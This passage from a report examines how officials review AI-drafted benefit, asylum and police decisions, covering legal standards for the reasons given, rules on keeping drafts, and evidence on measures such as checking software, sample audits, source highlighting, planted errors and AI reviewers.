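An official who approves a draft section by section most clearly adopts its reasoning when a fixed rule connects the sections. If the facts and the rule are right, the housing refusal follows by arithmetic, and it makes little difference who wrote the sentence explaining it. When a decision requires judgement, an official can approve ten true statements about an applicant's illness without weighing them against each other. Those approvals support the facts but not the conclusion that the applicant can work. For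 such decisions, the objection to reasons written after the fact is stronger than the argument that approval amounts to adoption.

Reasons can be wrong even when the official sincerely adopts them. An official who opens the son's payslip but misses that it covers two months has still taken a meaningful part in the decision and believes everything the refusal says. A complaint about automation would fail, so the household would have to challenge the income figure.

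In a 2025 case, the EU's Court of Justice came close to requiring that the grounds given for a decision be the true ones. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A plausible account written afterwards would not meet that standard. But the right covers only automated decisions, so an authority does not owe this explanation if its officials are meaningfully involved.

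### Explaining why the agency trusts the tool

American lawyers have also argued that an agency must justify its reliance on the software. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies that base regulations on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency using a language model must likewise explain how it chose and instructed the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. In their view, an agency would be acting arbitrarily if it adopted text from a tool known to make mistakes without giving that explanation.

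Ascher and Lewis wrote in response to plans to draft regulations with AI. One proposal, from the US DOGE Service, allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated plan to repeal rules. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how it applies to tools that officials use less heavily.

The argument should partly apply to individual cases, because the Act's standard covers many federal decisions about individuals as well as regulations. But state agencies, such as Colorado's unemployment office, are subject mainly to state law. An authority that issues thousands of letters a week also can't defend its model in each one. It could publish one account of its tests and refer to it in the letters, but the mother and son could not learn from a general error rate whether their own income figure was wrong.

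### The legal opinion on Britain's asylum tools

In an opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson applied older principles of English public law to the Home Office's summary and policy search tools. They found several grounds on which applicants could challenge decisions, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

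The first is the duty of inquiry, which requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before acting. The barristers think the Home Office risks breaching this duty if it has not properly examined the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and whether a method without AI would save as much time. The department's later checks on summaries help show that it made inquiries, but 22% of the summaries checked failed, so a court might ask why it kept using the tool.

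Two other grounds concern the individual decision. A caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or base the refusal on a mistake of fact. The minister later told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence, which weakens this argument in its general form. But an applicant would still win if they could show that their own caseworker had missed something important.

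The strongest argument is probably procedural fairness, because it does not depend on how carefully caseworkers read. The barristers conclude that applicants have a right to know that the department is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the summary. They think this matters most for interview summaries, which contain sensitive information that the applicant is well placed to correct. A court might answer that applicants do not receive a caseworker's private notes either. The barristers would reply that these tools create new text, which can leave out crucial facts before the caseworker considers them. Their opinion argues one side, and a court could still disagree.

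Judges can also act on a visible mistake without settling any of these questions. Epicenter.works reports that in July 2026 an Upper Tribunal judge found that the Home Office had cited a policy document that appears never to have existed when it refused asylum to a woman who had fled forced child marriage. The judge suspected an AI tool, but the refusal would have been just as flawed if a person had invented the document.

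### Disclosing AI drafts and keeping them

A court can compare a draft with the final decision only if someone has kept the draft. Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* describes a California law, signed in October 2025, that requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the official report. Police must also mark the report as written with the help of AI, and record who used the tool and which video and audio it drew on. The draft cannot count as an officer's statement. Utah had already required police to disclose their use of AI in reports.

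The rule on first drafts does more for oversight than the label, which shows only that AI was involved. With the draft, a defendant can see which sentences the officer changed and which false statements were already there.

Records also fail if staff work around them. Ferguson writes that some police chiefs did not know which reports involved AI because officers had copied the generated text into reports they presented as their own. Departments in Indiana and Colorado had deliberately switched off the software's default disclosure.

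California's law does not cover benefit decisions, and a benefits authority that copied it word for word would keep too few drafts. The first draft of the housing refusal contains the wrong income of €3,700, but not the new reasons that the model writes after the official corrects that figure. If those reasons contain a new mistake, the authority needs every regenerated version of the section to tell whether the model or the official introduced it.

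## Measures that help reviewers find more errors

To catch more mistakes before a letter goes out, an agency can change what reviewers see, add a second check or test the reviewers. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of the measures below with officials who review AI-drafted decisions. US benefit agencies have used three of them on decisions written by people, and the rest come from other kinds of work.

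| Measure | Where people have tried it | Did reviewers find more errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that checks drafts | US disability decisions | Probably a few more |
| Sample audits | US veterans' appeal decisions | No appreciable effect on appeals or reversals |
| Records of repeated faults | US disability decisions | Not measured |
| Judging the case first | One simulated review of a scientific paper | Not measured |
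| Highlighting the source | Court complaints read by law students | Not measured, but reading was faster |
| "Early draft" label | A business proposal | Not reported |
| Planted errors | Airport X-ray images | Apparently, when real targets are rare |
| AI reviewers | Psychology papers | AI found 93 of 100 errors, but no human reviewers took part |

### Software that checks the draft

At the US Social Security Administration (SSA), judges who hear disability appeals usually give the outcome to a decision writer, who drafts the decision. Since 2018, writers across the country have been able to check the draft with a program called Insight. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The law requires a fixed sequence of findings, such as whether the claimant is working and whether they could return to a past job. The agency's templates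 put these findings in a predictable order, so the software can extract them from the text. It then adds data from the case system and looks for about 30 kinds of fault. For example, if a decision cites a rule that depends on age, Insight checks the claimant's date of birth.

The program shows alerts but doesn't suggest an outcome. SSA (2024) says in its list of AI uses that the alerts let staff fix problems before the case moves on.

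*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general, has the best figures, which come from the office that reviews the judges' decisions. In a study of about 50,000 cases, analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Senior staff returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work and 21.5% of the others.

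Analysts chose whether to use Insight, so the more careful ones may have been more willing to try it. Some of the extra errors may also have been false alarms. In a separate study of two kinds of alert, more than 86% of the alerts were correct. However, 55 of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey did not find the alerts accurate.

The auditors could not tell whether Insight helped at the drafting stage, where an alert could prevent a wrong decision, because the agency had tracked too little. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations as limited.

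By the time of the audit, the agency had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight. Of 70 users in the hearing offices, seven said it made them faster and 16 said it made them slower. One user explained that most alerts appeared when the decision was complete, so acting on them meant rewriting part of it. A tool that drafts in sections could run the checks after each section instead.

Insight checks a decision for internal consistency and compares it with agency policy and a few database fields. The housing refusal would pass the first two checks, so the software could catch the error in the son's income only if the authority had another source for that figure, such as monthly wage data from employers.

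### A second person rereads a sample

For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the random selection as a natural experiment covering almost 600,000 cases. They found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals succeeded.

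This evidence is stronger than that for any other measure here, and it is discouraging, but the fault seems to lie in how the Board ran the programme. The Board also used the team's findings to produce the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, between 91% and 95%, so it had a reason to count few errors. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account of the research by the Stanford institute SIEPR, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that the team had cleared and veterans then appealed. Veterans probably appeal the weaker decisions, so the share of all cleared decisions with such a problem would be lower.

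The Board still ran a similar programme in 2023, when Curda (2023) described it to Congress for the Government Accountability Office. Attorneys used checklists to review about 300 of roughly 8,000 drafts a month. They counted an error only if most of the team agreed it was "undebatable". The judge could ignore the memo reporting an error, and the Board did not monitor whether judges corrected the errors. Over three years, the court had sent back about 80% of the decisions it reviewed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Lawyers can nearly always debate whether an explanation is adequate, so the team's standard was badly suited to finding this problem.

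Even a perfect audit of 5% of drafts directly corrects only 5% of the errors. Its greater value is that it can estimate how many errors reviewers miss, which a correction record cannot show. Suppose officials correct an error in 4% of drafts. A second person then rereads 400 approved letters against the file and finds errors in eight of them, or 2%. The officials have caught

4 / (4 + 2) = 67% of the errors

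With only eight errors found, the true share could be between about 50% and 80%. The second person will also miss some errors, which makes the estimate too favourable. If each letter took 14 minutes, as cases did in the Los Angeles audit, the exercise would take 93 hours.

The sample has to be random, and the second person should read the file before seeing what the first reviewer approved. Given the Board's experience, an agency would also be wise to assign the second review to someone whose managers don't benefit from a high accuracy rate.

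### Finding repeated faults in the records

Managers at the SSA's appeals office had some success with records of why cases went wrong. Analysts there used to describe problems in free text, but the office replaced this with an electronic form that recorded the reasons in fixed categories. The office could then tabulate the reasons by court or hearing office, with the most common combinations shaded darkest.

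Glaze and colleagues report that these tables showed managers which policies caused the most serious errors. The office reviewed those areas more closely, put training material online and made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance. It found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had been skipping steps in the analysis to save time, which usually did no harm but sometimes led to a decision that broke the rules.

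The chapter gives no error rates from before and after, so it is unclear whether this reduced errors. Output rose from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, but the office had also set productivity standards and reorganised its work.

Recording errors achieves little if nobody analyses them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals sent its judges and attorneys a monthly digest of every error its team found, but officials told the Government Accountability Office that they had not fully analysed trends in the most common errors or their causes.

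Such analysis should be more useful with AI drafts, because a weakness in a template or model can affect every similar case. For example, a compulsory field for the pay period would help with every later payslip that covers two months.

In the opinion piece *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner, warns that careful staff can hide a tool's weakness by quietly correcting its errors, case after case. Hopkins proposes logging serious corrections as near misses and counting how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft. Nobody has tested the proposal, but it would take little time. If officials correct 4% of drafts and need ten seconds to classify each correction, they would spend less than seven minutes on this per thousand drafts.

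Distrust could be a bigger problem. Officials who expect managers to rank them by their corrections may stop recording them, or start making trivial ones. Glaze and colleagues suggest that when agencies log what their staff do, managers promise not to use the data in performance evaluations. An agency that made this promise could not compare individual officials' correction rates to find those who miss errors.

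### Judging the case before seeing the draft

Reviewers cannot copy the AI's evaluation if they have to complete their own before seeing it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool that works this way, for assessing documents such as grant proposals against set criteria. Once reviewers have finished, the software puts the two evaluations side by side and marks the differences. For each criterion, it shows the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning, and the software logs what they write.

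Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this order helps. Their only evaluation was a simulated review of one computer science paper to demonstrate the software. They did not compare reviewers who judged first with those who saw the AI's view first.

The SNAP experiment indirectly supports having reviewers write down their own answer before they see a suggestion, because wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on easy questions. If the caseworkers had answered first, their answer would often have contradicted the suggestion and given them a reason to look again. The experiment cannot show how many would then have kept the right answer.

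Judging the whole case before reading the draft would use up much of the time that the draft was meant to save. A quicker version would cover only the facts that determine the result. In the housing case, the official would enter the household size, rent and monthly income from the file. Only then would the software open the draft and point out any differences.

Suppose officials get the income wrong in 5% of cases and the model gets it wrong in 2%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 0.1% of cases, and the official has to resolve a difference in about 7%. Shared mistakes would be more common in practice, because a payslip that covers two months can cause a person and a model to make the same error. The method suits figures and dates better than judgements. An official could record a provisional view on whether an asylum seeker is credible, but a program could not easily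 tell whether the draft's reasoning matched it.

### Highlighting the source instead of summarising it

Highlighting keeps officials reading the original file, whereas a summary gives them new text about it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about the facts and legal claims. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither.

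Students with highlighting alone took an average of 15 minutes 41 seconds, 30% less than students without AI, who took 22 minutes 18 seconds. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both aids seemed slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

It isn't clear why highlighting helped. The software shaded each word according to how much it had influenced the model's summary, and nobody had designed this shading for readers. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers were shaded, so they probably weren't just reading off the answers.

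The experiment did not test whether highlighting helps people catch AI errors, because the researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had both judged the AI's summary fit to publish (58 out of 100). The students also had no time limit. A one-sentence summary is so different from a summary of a 50-page asylum interview that the lack of benefit here is only weak evidence about the Home Office's tool.

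One clear advantage of highlighting is that it cannot add a false statement to the file. It could still cause an omission if the reader skips a passage the software left unshaded, such as the one about the second arrest in the asylum example. In a parallel study, Nielsen and colleagues found that students divided their time between the parts of a complaint the same way with and without highlighting, which is mildly reassuring.

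An agency can also combine the two. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony. It breaks a summary into short facts and highlights the passage in the testimony that supports each one. It can also show two AI summaries side by side and link the facts they share. If one summary mentioned both arrests and the other only one, the caseworker would see that one arrest had no match. This wouldn't help if both summaries left out the same fact.

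### Marking the text as an early draft

Fluent writing can make a document look more finished than it is. Atlassian, a workplace software company, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests for IT help. The proposal had two serious flaws. It described a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

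Reviewers who read a version polished by AI spent 62% longer on the review than those who read a rough version, but were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure. The reported reading speeds suggest that the polished version was also longer, which may explain part of the effect.

A third group read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. The share of reviewers who considered the proposal highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and this group was as willing to criticise it as the group that had read the rough version. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of the polish. But it does not report how many flaws this group found, and people can be willing to criticise a text without noticing what is wrong with it.

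An agency could try a label at almost no cost. Its effect would probably wear off, though, because officials would see it on every draft, every day, while Atlassian's reviewers saw it once. Managers and workers over 45 noticed the flaws about equally often with and without the polish, so any benefit may go mainly to newer staff.

Given the better results with the rough version, software that produces drafts in sections could also show the facts as a plain list and have the model write polished reasons only after the official has approved the facts.

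### Planting errors on purpose

Airports test their security screeners by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. When a screener spots one, the screen immediately shows that it was a test. Many countries require this, and airports use the results to identify weak screeners, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which planted targets made people better at finding rare real ones.

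A benefits office could do the same with drafts. The software would change one figure in a draft, for example by doubling an income, and keep the correct version. If the official approved the draft, the software would stop the letter, show the official the error and restore the right figure. The software must never fail to do this, because a letter sent with a planted error would harm a real applicant. Using closed cases would avoid this risk, but every test would then take extra reviewing time.

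Planted errors directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If 50 officials each receive two in a month and together catch 80 of the 100, the office's true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The range is wider for one official, even after a full year of tests: someone who catches 19 of 24 could have a true rate from 58% to 93%. The results are therefore better suited to judging the office's procedures than to ranking its staff.

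The tests could also make checking more worthwhile. In Lijo's model, reviewers spend 4.3 minutes on each draft when 2% of drafts are wrong. If the office planted errors in another 2%, and reviewers took them as seriously as real ones, the best checking time would rise to 7.8 minutes. Reviewers would still miss errors in 0.85% of drafts, but half of those errors would be planted ones that the software stops. Real errors in issued letters would therefore fall by half, while each draft would take 3.5 minutes longer to check. The model's prediction fails if reviewers learn that missing a planted error has no consequences.

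Realistic errors are hard to make. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some projected weapons look artificial, which could weaken the effect. An office could copy real mistakes from its correction records and create omissions by deleting a sentence from a draft. It should tell officials about the programme in advance, since those who discover it by accident may feel that their managers have set a trap.

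### AI reviewers and the final read

Language models can also review drafts. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, but the best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so an agency that wants a second AI review should use a different model.

GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents per paper, but paying someone to read its comments would cost far more. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were justified. All the systems together made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. They would make far fewer on a two-page letter, but officials who repeatedly have to dismiss comments may stop reading them. Newer models may catch more errors, but that alone would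 not reduce the number of comments.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. The systems received only the altered papers, so they couldn't compare them with the originals. An AI reviewer that receives only the finished letter has the same problem. The refusal in *Kariminezhad* could seem complete to anyone who didn't know about the employer's second letter.

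Giving the AI reviewer the case file should help, just as listing the facts first helped in Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes. But it may not be enough. Litvak cites a 2025 experiment in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of the text.

A person should therefore do a final read of the whole decision against the file. Source citations, like those in the Default Assistant, lead from the letter to the file, but to find omissions the official has to start with the file and check where the letter deals with each document.

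In the housing case, the letter takes the rent from the lease and the income from the payslip, but uses nothing from a note that the son will move out in June, so the official has to decide whether the note matters. In *Kariminezhad*, the employer's second letter would have stood out in the same way. A simple program could list every document that the draft never cites. It would miss an unused fact in a document that the draft does cite, such as the pay period on the payslip, so for long documents the list should also show uncited pages.

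People often miss omissions too, as the doctors who reviewed patient messages did, but an official who reads the file first at least has something to compare the letter with.

The final read also takes the most staff time of these measures. Home Office staff spent about 72 minutes on an interview transcript without the summary tool. An agency could limit the full read to refusals and reductions, where a mistake takes money or legal status away from someone. It would then need sample audits to find mistakes in its approvals.
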